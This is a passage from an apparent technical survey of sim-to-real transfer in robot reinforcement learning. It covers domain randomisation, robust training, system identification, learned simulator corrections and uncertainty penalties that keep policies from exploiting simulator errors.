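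Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, used trials on real robots to choose the ranges over which the simulator's parameters are randomised. Testing each set of ranges takes a full training run and several real trials, so their method, Bayesian Domain Randomization (BayRn), has to limit the number of tests. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to predict the real return for untried ranges, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. BayRn then tries the ranges with the largest expected improvement. It needs only one number from each real trial, the return.

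The tasks were swinging up a pendulum and swinging a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers trained 20 policies per method and ran each five times. Policies trained without randomisation failed to transfer. On the pendulum, BayRn and fixed ranges both had a median above the success threshold, but the results for fixed ranges varied much more. BayRn also did better on the ball task. The comparison probably overstates BayRn's advantage, because the experimenters drew the fixed ranges at random. For the pendulum's masses and lengths, the centre of a range could be 20% off, whereas an engineer would normally centre it on the value in the data sheet.

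BayRn's final averages for the pendulum's masses and lengths were within 5% of the data sheet, yet policies trained on the data-sheet values alone had failed. Muratore and colleagues think these small differences add up to very different motion. BayRn also helps against exploitation because it scores ranges by real returns. A range scores badly if it leads to a policy that relies on a trick that works only in simulation, even if nobody knows what the trick is.

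OpenAI automated the choice without real returns for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to the lower or upper end of its range and draws the others at random.
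2. It records how many successes the policy achieves in the episode.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, it widens the range at that end. If the average is below a low threshold, it narrows it.

This saves the engineer from adjusting dozens of ranges by hand and lets the policy start training on an easier task. OpenAI hypothesises that with enough variety, a network with memory can't memorise a solution for each simulator, so it learns to work out the physics as it goes.

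People still choose the parameters, the thresholds and how much to widen the ranges at each step, and these choices are another specification that can be wrong. The ranges also depend on what the policy can cope with in simulation, whether or not such physics exists in reality. If a policy had a trick that worked at every friction level, it would pass the thresholds and the program would keep widening the friction range.

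As well as randomising the simulator, OpenAI's team recorded how the real hand's joints moved, added missing tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers, and adjusted the model to match the recordings. This improved performance significantly. A rough match was enough as a starting point for the cube.

Randomisation ranges are still hard to judge without a real robot. Narrow ranges make the simulated task easier, so a policy's score in simulation can't show whether its ranges were well chosen. DrEureka, for example, had to choose among its policies by running them on a real robot.

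### Training for the worst case

Robust methods replace the average with a minimum. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer specifies a set of possible transition models, and training looks for the policy with the best return in whichever model is worst for it:

maximise over θ: the minimum of J(θ, ξ) over all ξ in the set

A trick that fails in even one of these models gains nothing from working in the others. The drawback is that one implausible model can determine the policy. Take the three gaits from the previous section and add an icy floor:

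| Gait | Grippy | Slippery | Icy | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Tiny steps | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.00 | 2 |
| Moderate steps | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 | 1 |

Without the icy floor, moderate steps have both the highest average score and the best worst case. With it, moderate steps still have the highest average, but tiny steps have the best worst case. A robot trained for the worst case would therefore take tiny steps and, if it never met ice, would earn 5 points on average instead of 6. If the icy floor came up more often in training, tiny steps would have the highest average too, so ordinary randomisation can also produce overcautious policies when its ranges are too wide.

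EPOpt compromises between the two objectives by focusing on the worst episodes. In simulated tests, Muratore and colleagues found that it performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under hard ones, such as low friction.

*Adversarial training* replaces the list of models with a second agent that learns to push or hinder the first and is rewarded when the first does badly. This adversary can look for weaknesses that engineers did not anticipate. However, Muratore and colleagues note that an adversary without limits can make the task impossible, so that the first agent learns nothing. Engineers therefore have to set these limits, just as they have to set the ranges for randomisation. For the Rubik's cube hand, OpenAI used disturbances from random networks instead of a trained adversary, to stand in for physical effects that the simulator still lacked.

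Disturbances may well break exploits that need a precise sequence of moves, like the one in Q\*bert. They would do less against the sliding walker, because its overlapping legs could keep producing phantom forces after a push.

### When randomisation is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that a policy can do well in the real world without any real data, under four conditions:

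- The real world is one of the simulators in the set.
- The policy has memory, so it can use what has happened so far to work out which world it is in.
- From any state, the agent can reach any other within D steps on average, if it acts suitably.
- The set is finite, or else training has a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world.

With M simulators and a task of H steps, the policy with the best average return then falls short of the best real policy by at most a constant times

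D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

The loss can grow with the task's length, but more slowly than the length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, a task four times as long has half the loss per step.

Chen and colleagues construct a policy that learns about its world while acting and loses at most C points in any of the M simulators, so its losses across all of them add up to at most MC. The policy with the best average return must have a total loss at least as low. Since no single loss can be negative, that policy loses at most MC in the real world, which is one of the M.

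The conditions exclude many tasks. If a robot falls and no action can return it to standing, the third condition fails, and Chen and colleagues show that the loss can then grow in proportion to the length of the task. The limit on the loss is also too high to be of practical use. With D = 10, M = 10 and the constant set to 1, it drops below the worst possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 commands a second.

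For an infinite set of simulators, such as one with a continuous range of friction values, the main term of the limit is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, doubling all ten ranges halves that probability ten times, which makes the main term 1,024 times as large. This is only an upper limit, but it gives a theoretical reason not to make the ranges wider than necessary.

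### The pivoting study

Some engineers conclude from results like Jakobi's that a simple simulator with the right noise can work better than a detailed one. A frequently cited example is *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017), in which a Baxter, a fairly cheap two-armed robot, held a tool between two fingers and had to rotate it to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and adjusting its grip.

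Their simulator consisted of a few equations for two linked rods. Friction at the fingers slowed the tool with a torque of

−μ_v × ω − μ_c × f × sign(ω)

where ω is the tool's speed of rotation, f is the force of the grip, and μ_v and μ_c are friction coefficients. During training, Antonova and Cruciani varied the friction by up to 10% and added random delays of up to 10% to the movements of the arm and fingers. The longer paper on the same project, Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task*, explains that precise friction values are infeasible to measure, since they depend on the materials, the deformation of the fingers and possibly even the flow of air.

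The policy reached the target in about 93% of 30 real trials with the tool that the simulator modelled. Its success rate was about 83% with a second tool of a different material, whose friction nobody had measured. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it.

Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's simplified treatment of control. What mattered most was reproducing Baxter's slow, imprecise responses to commands. Their own simulator, though simpler overall, did this better than V-REP, which assumes nearly instant, precise responses. The comparison included only one detailed simulator, and the two simulators differed in both their control model and their noise, so it doesn't show what the noise contributed.

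In simulation, the policy still reached the target 40% of the time when friction differed from the training value by 250% to 500%. It had trained with variations of only 10%, so much of this tolerance probably came from feedback. The policy receives the tool's angle at every step and can correct its movements.

### Errors that every copy shares

Drawing new friction coefficients for the pivoting simulator changes the numbers in its friction formula but not the formula itself. If real friction follows a different law, no choice of coefficients will reproduce it. Varying parameters also doesn't correct errors in a physics engine's code. For example, PhysX threw cans out of a basket, and making the can heavier barely changed this. The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because the real world is then not in the set of simulators being sampled.

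The simulated Rubik's cube is a milder example. It was built from 26 rigid pieces, which MuJoCo allows to overlap slightly. This behaved much like the give of a real cube under pressure, so OpenAI's team wrote no special physics for it. Every copy of the simulator shared this approximation, however widely its parameters were varied. The approximation may have been harmless, but randomising the cube's friction or size would not have revealed a problem.

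Engineers can also randomise the solver's own settings, such as the time step or the contact stiffness, but even this may not stop an agent from using an exploit. The integration error that propelled Sims's twitching swimmers adds energy whatever the time step, so twitching would still raise the reward in every copy of the simulator. Randomisation discourages an exploit only if it makes the exploit lower the reward often enough. Switching at random between physics engines might do that, provided that the engines don't share the error.

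### Exploitation or robustness

Most of these experiments compare real performance with and without randomisation. An improvement can mean that the policy stopped exploiting the simulator's errors, or that it learned to cope with friction and masses that nobody knew exactly. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the PPO policy failed on the Ball-Balancer because of a wrong friction value. If so, the randomised policies succeeded because they were robust, and the result is weak evidence about exploitation. The same doubt applies to the results of BayRn and of Vuong and colleagues, because neither team identified an exploit that disappeared.

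The best evidence about exploitation comes from studies that found the mechanism. Jakobi and colleagues changed only the amount of noise in the simulator, and could explain how one controller relied on having no noise and another on having too much, though these were single cases. In Ha and Schmidhuber's study, a learned model generated the game, and raising the temperature made the game more random, so that scores in it no longer overstated how well the agent played the real one. But that randomness acted on the model's predictions, which were the source of the error. Randomising the masses in a physics engine doesn't change its contact code, so any errors in that code remain.

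A cleaner test would use two copies of a simulator, identical except that one has a known bug and the other has it repaired. Researchers would train all the policies in the faulty copy, randomising friction and masses for only some of them, and then run every policy in both copies at the same known friction and masses. Unknown parameters could not affect the result, so if return fell less from the faulty copy to the repaired one for the randomised policies, they relied less on the bug. None of the studies in this section ran this test.

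## Correcting the simulator with real data

A recording of the real robot can reveal errors that randomisation can't remove because every copy of the simulator shares them. Engineers replay the recorded commands in the simulator, see where the simulated motion differs from the real motion, and adjust the simulator to reduce the difference.

### System identification

*System identification* means fitting a simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, to recordings. The data are the robot's states and commands at every time step. In the simplest version, the engineer looks for

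the ξ that minimises Σ |s_next − f(s, a, ξ)|²

where the sum runs over all recorded steps, s_next is the state that really followed state s and action a, and f is the simulator's prediction with physics ξ. Unlike Bayesian Domain Randomization, which uses only the return of each real trial, system identification gets an error for every step, but it needs sensors that record the states.

Several simulator settings can fit the same recordings. Suppose a force of 10 newtons accelerates a real cart at 2 m/s². A simulated cart of 5 kg without friction matches this, and so does one of 4 kg with 2 newtons of friction. At 20 newtons, the first accelerates at 4 m/s² and the second at 4.5 m/s². An engineer who recorded only the 10-newton push can't tell which simulated cart is right, and a policy that learns to push harder may rely on an acceleration the real cart doesn't have.

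There may also be no parameter setting that makes the simulator match the data. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, recorded a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and fitted a second one, Isaac Gym, to the recordings. They adjusted the mass and centre of mass of the robot's base and the gains of its 23 joint controllers. When they replayed one second of commands, the body ended up on average 80.8 mm from its recorded position before the fit and 77.6 mm after it. Most of the difference between the two simulators evidently came from something these parameters don't describe.

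### A learned motor model for ANYmal

Motors are often the hardest part of a robot to model. Software delays, the motor's control loop, gears and friction all affect how a command turns into torque. ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, also has springs in its joint drives, and an earlier hand-written model of such a drive had nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) kept a physics engine for ANYmal's rigid body and replaced the motor model with a small neural network, called an *actuator network*.

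The researchers collected data by making the real ANYmal robot move its feet up and down at various heights and speeds, and pushing it by hand, for less than four minutes. All twelve joints have identical drives, so their readings could be pooled, and 400 readings a second from each joint gave more than a million examples. The network's inputs are a joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. It learned to predict the torque that the robot's sensors measured. On recordings held back from training, its typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor that delivers any commanded torque instantly.

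A policy trained with this network ran at 1.5 m/s on the real robot, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. Another got the robot back on its feet from all nine poses the team tried. Policies trained with the idealised motor, or with a conventional motor model that the team had spent more than a week tuning, could not take one step without falling. The training was otherwise identical, so the difference in transfer came from the motor model. This seems more like an ordinary transfer failure than exploitation, because the robot's legs shook violently and Hwangbo and colleagues attributed the shaking to inaccurately modelled delays.

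### Corrections without torque sensors

Many robots cannot measure torque. Their recordings show where the joints went, but a network has no correct torque to learn from. Several projects therefore train a correction Δ, which the simulator adds to each command so that

f_sim(s, a + Δ) ≈ f_real(s, a)

A program puts the simulated robot into a state recorded from the real robot, issues the recorded command plus a correction from a neural network, and rewards the network when the simulated motion stays close to the recorded motion. If the simulated legs are too strong, the network learns to weaken their commands. Engineers then train the robot's policy in simulation with the correction in place. They leave the correction out on the real robot because its motors are already weaker.

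Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, used this method for an arm on a four-legged robot, correcting torques instead of commands. *ASAP* used it for the G1's ankles, and Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, extended it to all 29 of their G1's joints:

| Project | Recordings | What the network corrects | Result on the real robot |
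|---|---|---|---|
| Fey, Margolis and colleagues | Test signals to the arm, about 50 seconds per joint, and 5 minutes of random torques | Torques in the arm | Longer throws, closer to the simulated distance |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 clips of kicks, jumps and similar movements, with motion capture | Commands to four ankle joints | Position error down from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a movement not in the recordings |
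| Fey, Nguyen and colleagues | 6.5 minutes of walking, with onboard sensors only | Commands to all joints | 20% less torque when running, 43% less error in the force applied by the hand |

Other work varies the network's output. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) uses recorded positions to learn the entire mapping from control signal to torque for a muscle-driven arm. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) considers both torque and command corrections for legged robots. It notes that a torque correction can capture more because it acts at every simulation step, while a command correction acts only when the policy does.

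A correction network can exploit its own training setup, because it is rewarded for matching the recording whatever caused the mismatch. In MuJoCo's soft contact model, a standing robot's feet have to sink slightly into the floor before the floor pushes back. In the G1 model of Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, raising the body by 2 mm roughly halves that push. If a replay starts with the feet at the wrong height, the network learns to correct for the bad start instead of for the motors. The team therefore trained further networks to infer the right foot position from the joint and balance sensors. In a test between two simulators, the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs with this method, compared with 49.8% with a cruder estimate.

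The jumping experiment by Fey, Nguyen and colleagues is the best evidence about exploitation. Policies trained with and without the correction first learned to copy a reference jump, and both worked on the robot. The researchers then trained them further to jump as high as possible. After that, the uncorrected policy failed on landing, while the corrected one jumped higher and landed safely. They call this consistent with exploitation of the motor model. The timing supports them, since the model's error did serious harm only once training rewarded extra height. However, a higher jump also means a harder landing, so the error could have caused the failure even if it hadn't increased the simulated height.

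### Why a good average fit is not enough

These fits all minimise an average error over the recordings, but a policy trained in the fitted simulator will visit different states. ANYmal's actuator network had a typical error of 0.97 newton-metres on the trained policies' motions, about 30% higher than on the held-back recordings.

A trained policy can run into a simulator's errors far more often than the recorded data would suggest. Suppose a simulator is right about everything except one kind of skid, which makes up 0.1% of the recordings, so its average error on them is tiny. If the simulated skid happens to be a fast way to travel, a policy may learn to skid half the time, which is 500 times as often as in the recordings.

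Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build this ratio into a guarantee. For a policy π, let c(π) be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy visits them and how often the recordings do. Let π̂ be the best policy in the fitted simulator. In reality it falls short of any other policy π′ by at most

½ × (c(π̂) + c(π′)) × K × ε

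where ε is the average prediction error on the recordings and K is a constant that grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon. The c(π′) term is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to find a good policy whose states were hardly ever recorded. The c(π̂) term is the real drawback. Nobody knows π̂ in advance, and training favours states where the simulator is too optimistic, which are often the states with little data.

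Their remedy is to collect data with the policies themselves:

1. Fit the simulator and find a good policy for it.
2. Run that policy on the real system and record what happens.
3. Add these recordings to the dataset, along with about as many from a separate exploration procedure, such as an expert's demonstrations.
4. Refit the simulator to everything collected so far, and repeat.

This removes c(π̂) from the guarantee if some simulator of the chosen type can fit all the data well. The exploration data matter when the simulator makes the opposite error and underrates a good gait. No policy trained in that simulator will use the gait, so running those policies will never correct the mistake. Amigo and colleagues used much the same procedure to patch the G1's learned simulator.

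A simulator that fits real data more closely can produce worse policies. *ASAP* compared its method, which corrects the simulator's commands, with a network that corrected the simulator's predicted states directly. Over one second of replay, the state correction had the lowest error in the positions of the joints relative to the body, at 21.5 mm against 22.9 mm for the command correction. Yet policies trained with it succeeded on only 67% of the hardest movements in Isaac Sim, while policies from the uncorrected simulator succeeded on all of them. The state correction also had a larger error in the position of the whole body in space, at 68.1 mm against 37.9 mm for the command correction, so checking only the joints would have favored the wrong simulator.

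### Policy-aware simulator learning

Dann and colleagues replace the average over recordings with a worst case over policies. If V(π, M) is the return of policy π in the real world M, and V(π, M̂) its return in the simulator M̂, their objective is to

minimise over M̂: the maximum over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

They describe this as a game. One player looks for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most, and the other refits the simulator to shrink that difference. Searching all policies for the largest difference is impractical, so the algorithm looks for prediction errors instead:

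1. Collect real transitions with a data-collecting policy.
2. Train a *critic*, a network that scores next states, to score real ones higher than simulated ones. A limit on how steeply the scores may change turns the average difference into an estimate of how far apart the real and simulated states are.
3. Adjust the simulator to reduce the difference that the critic finds.
4. Train the data-collecting policy with the critic's error estimate as its reward, so that it seeks out the states where the simulator is worst.
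5. Repeat.

The main theorem bounds the largest difference between real and simulated return by γ × L × E. Here, E is the largest total prediction error, with later errors discounted, that any policy can accumulate in the real world, and L is the steepest rate at which the return predicted by the simulator changes with the state.

Because E measures distances, this limit remains useful for the tiny errors that make the simulation lemma useless. If every prediction is off by a micrometre, γ is 0.99, and the return changes by at most 10 points per metre, then the difference is at most about 0.001 points.

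The paper calls the theorem a duality, but the theorem proves only an upper limit. A policy can accumulate large prediction errors that have no effect on its return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a simulator can be good for control without predicting. Their objective leaves out errors in predicting the static, but their critic includes them, so a simulator that predicted the static badly would keep drawing the data-collecting policy towards the television.

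In a first test, on five simulated control tasks, the starting data contained too few difficult events, such as ground contact and joints hitting their limits. The algorithm's prediction errors for these events were smaller than a conventionally fitted simulator's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. But the conventional simulator was fitted only to the starting data, so much of the gain may come from having better data.

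In a second, fairer test, each method could take a million steps in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely in each learned simulator. Policies trained in the new algorithm's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in conventional simulators, fitted to data from a reward-seeking policy, failed on three. The two methods differed in how they collected data and how they fitted the simulator, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. It also involved no physical robot, which would need more than five and a half hours to take a million steps at 50 steps a second.

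### Repairing transitions from preferences

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to repair a learned simulator without new recordings. A judge compares two simulated moves and picks the more physically plausible one. Most people can do this, because they can see that a figure shouldn't walk through a wall even if they couldn't solve a maze. The question has to be about plausibility, because a judge asked which run does the task better might prefer a shortcut through the wall.

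The answers change the transition model directly. If the simulator gives move A the probability p(A) and move B the probability p(B), the method takes the chance that a judge prefers A to be

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the simulator assigns a 60% probability to passing through a wall and 20% to stopping in front of it. The predicted chance that the judge prefers stopping is then 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. If the judge prefers stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

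Most of RENEW's questions cover situations where the simulator's predictions are least certain. RENEW trains three networks on the same data and starts imagined moves more often in states where their predictions disagree. It measures the disagreement again after each round of answers.

In the experiments the judge was a program that knew the true rules, so the results don't show how well people would do. The researchers trained simulators of small mazes on a few hundred recorded moves and then repaired them with 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the share of moves that each simulator predicted correctly:

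| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A comparison provides much less information than a recording because it shows only which of two moves is better. To learn a simulator from scratch, the method needed about a million comparisons to match the results from 1,000 recorded moves, though it did far better on one puzzle.

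Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors but did not train policies in the repaired simulators, so it is unknown how much exploitation remained. If a maze has 400 possible moves, an accuracy of 97.2% leaves about 11 predicted wrongly, and a policy may be able to exploit just one of them if it lets the agent take a shortcut through a wall. RENEW is also likely to miss errors on which all three networks agree.

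### Transferring exploration

A simulator can also help without being corrected. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, use a simulator to find behaviour that gathers informative data on the real robot, then learn the final policy from those data. Making useful contact with an object takes less precision than completing a task with it, so exploration may still work despite simulator errors that would cause a policy trained in simulation to complete the task to fail.

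Their example works like a combination lock. An agent takes 20 steps and has two actions at each. It must choose the first action 19 times in a row to reach the state where the last step can earn the full reward. The simulator is correct until that last step, where its reward is too low, so the best policy in simulation always chooses the second action. An agent that starts from this policy and tries random variations has at best a 1 in 524,288 chance per attempt of reaching the crucial state. An exploration policy trained to reach every state in the simulator gets there on its first attempt, and the agent then sees the real reward.

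The general theorem uses the same δ as the simulation lemma, the largest error in a next-step probability. For tasks of H steps with A actions and at most 1 point per step, direct transfer loses at most 2H²δ points. In the worst case, an agent that merely adds random variations to the transferred policy needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with H to do much better. With exploration policies, the number grows only as a power of H, provided that

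δ ≤ λ / (64 × d × H × A³)

Here d is the number of features needed to describe the transitions, and λ, which is at most 1, measures how well policies can reach all those features in the simulator. The agent also has to act at random after following an exploration policy for part of the task, because the real world may have features that the simulator lacks.

With two actions, this strict condition limits δ to at most 1/(512H), so direct transfer loses at most H/256 points, or 0.4% of the maximum possible return. When the theorem applies, direct transfer therefore "fails" only in that it can't efficiently remove this small shortfall. The required number of trials is also far too large to use as a budget, since halving the acceptable shortfall multiplies that number by 256.

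Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck to the edge of a table with a Franka arm. The policies failed when transferred directly to the real robot, even with randomisation. The researchers then compared two ways of continuing training on the robot. When the transferred policy learned from data it had collected itself, it failed in all six attempts. In the second method, the data came from 15 exploration policies, which had been trained in simulation to behave differently from one another. These moved the puck more often, and the transferred policy learned the task in all six attempts.

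Exploration policies can exploit the simulator too, but this costs only wasted trials, because the final policy learns from what the real puck did.

### Broken robots and further exploits

Collecting real data can require many recordings and damage the robot. Two G1 robots broke while Gao and colleagues were recording agile movements, which overheated the joint motors. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints. In the throwing project, two links of the robot's arm failed under the load, and the team had to reinforce the arm. Neither team attributes the damage to an exploit. But a policy that exploits an overly strong simulated motor will command torques that a real motor can't sustain. When the G1's uncorrected running policy tried to reach 3 m/s, the motors overheated within seconds and only the robot's built-in protection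 stopped it.

Policy-aware learning could damage a real robot, because its data-collecting policy seeks out the states that the simulator predicts least accurately. In the tests, these included hard ground contacts and joints hitting their limits. A simulated robot can repeat such collisions indefinitely, but engineers would have to restrict the search on a real one, which would leave some of the simulator's worst errors unrecorded. RENEW avoids this risk because its judges see only imagined moves.

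Repairing one bug can also lead training to exploit another. Suppose walking without exploiting a bug earns 100 points, and three separate bugs would allow policies that earn 150, 120 and 105. Training first produces the 150-point policy. Engineers run it on the robot and repair the simulator, and the next round of training produces the 120-point policy. Every round requires another risky trial, but in this example the simulator overrates the policy by less each time, so engineers could stop once the simulated and real returns were close enough.

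Correcting a neural network simulator can also create new errors. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a simulator's average prediction error rose from 0.038 to 0.043 after training on 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the starting states. RENEW's targeted questions reduced it to 0.026.

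## Keeping the policy where the simulator is reliable

Engineers who can't fix a simulator any further can still limit how much a policy gains from the simulator's unreliable parts. They can shorten simulated rollouts, lower the reward where predictions are doubtful, or keep the policy close to one that already works. Researchers developed most of these methods for learned simulators, which tend to be accurate only where they have plenty of data.

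### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which never lets a learned simulator run for long:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store every step.
2. Train an ensemble of networks on the stored steps to predict the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored states at random and let the policy act for k simulated steps from each. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
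4. Train the policy on these imagined steps, and repeat.

The starting state comes from a real run, so a policy can practise the 900th step this way without first simulating the 899 before it. Prediction errors build up over only k steps.

The paper also limits how far the return from such rollouts can overstate the real return. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is the discount factor and h the effective horizon, the limit simplifies to

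2 × (h² × γ^k × ε_π + k × h × ε_m)

Here ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the simulator's error on the states that the new policy visits. A longer rollout shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The first simulated step lowers the total only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. If ε_m is half of ε_π and γ is 0.99, the best rollout length k is 69 steps.

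Without a direct measurement of ε_m, the theory requires assuming that the simulator's error grows by twice the change in the policy, which makes the best rollout length k zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the growth, and found that the error grew less under new policies when the simulator was trained on more data. The formula still doesn't give a useful guarantee. With ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, it allows the return to be overstated by about 1,690 points, although the return can't exceed 100. Like the safe horizon, the formula is mainly a reason to keep rollouts short.

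In the experiments, MuJoCo stood in for the real world. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, a standard algorithm that uses no simulator, reached with 3 million. The Hopper policy's simulated and real returns agreed closely. Across the tasks, the simulators tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates.

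Long rollouts can also do badly for reasons other than simulator error. In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) varied how far ahead several planning algorithms looked. Looking 20 to 40 steps ahead worked best, even when the planner used the true dynamics. They attributed this to the difficulty of searching through longer plans.

MBPO is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes typical versions that use 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that adapts to where the simulator seems reliable.

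### A penalty for uncertainty

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. MBPO then loses its first step, so no real experience corrects a policy that wanders into a badly simulated region. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept the short rollouts but replaced the reward r with

r − λu

where u estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

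Suppose a robot has three ways of moving a box. Pushing it is familiar. Jamming it against a wall makes the simulator shoot it forward, which is a glitch. Rolling it over its edge works well, but the recordings contain few examples. With λ = 2:

| Action | Simulated reward | u | Reward after penalty | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Jam against the wall | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
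| Roll over the edge | 11 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

With the penalty, the policy learns to push the box instead of jamming it. The penalty also makes rolling score lower than pushing, although rolling is actually the best action. A λ between 1 and 1.2 would have selected rolling, but nobody could have known that from the recordings. If every network had learned the same mistake, so that u for the glitch were only 0.5, jamming would score 11 and again be the highest-scoring action.

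Yu and colleagues prove that if u never understates the simulator's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the simulator is never higher than its real return. The trained policy's real return then falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty the other policy accumulates in the simulator. That total should be very small for the recorded behaviour, so the trained policy should do about as well as that behaviour or better.

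The practical version lacks this guarantee. Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward, and u is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. Yu and colleagues found this accurate enough, and they set λ by hand.

MOPO was tested on 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. It averaged 36.7, while MBPO, which lacks the penalty, averaged 23.5. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 sets. On the remaining set, a mix of expert and mediocre hopping, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while plain imitation of the recordings scored 111.9.

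A policy trained with the penalty can still learn behavior that isn't in the recorded data. MOPO used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to train a policy that made it jump. The policy scored 4,017 points under the new reward, while the best recorded run would have scored 1,809. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined the same kind of penalty with PPO, for use on real robots.

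### Ending the rollout in unfamiliar states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard boundary by using a detector to label each state-action pair as known or unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves it to an extra state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step. The policy therefore can't gain from a simulator flaw at an unknown pair, however large the simulated reward there.

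The guarantee assumes that the simulator's next-step probabilities are off by at most α wherever the detector marks them as known. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and the starting states are correct, the simulator overstates a policy's return by at most 2γh²α. With h = 100 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 20, while returns can range from −100 to 100.

The simulator can underrate a good policy by much more, because HALT penalizes it for entering unknown territory even if nothing bad would happen there. That part of the error is at most 200 × γ^T points, where T is the step at which the policy first enters unknown territory. The limit is 73 points if T is 100 and 1.3 points if T is 500.

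Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas a policy that enters the HALT state can never leave it. Both original guarantees assume the reward is known, although the penalty can be extended to cover errors in a predicted reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward.

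*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts at unfamiliar transitions, but with a reward of zero afterwards. This lowers a policy's return only if the policy would otherwise have earned more than zero from that point on. In a task with mostly penalties, such as losing a point for every second of delay, a policy could exploit the safeguard by seeking out unfamiliar transitions to end the rollout early.

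### Which measure of uncertainty works best

MOPO and MOReL need an estimate of the simulator's error, and researchers have proposed many. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six of them on D4RL's HalfCheetah and Hopper robots.

In one test, they trained simulators on one set of recordings and measured their errors on others. The other test used policies that exploited the simulator. Lu and colleagues trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and recorded their imagined rollouts. They then loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo to see what should have happened next. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

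| Penalty | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
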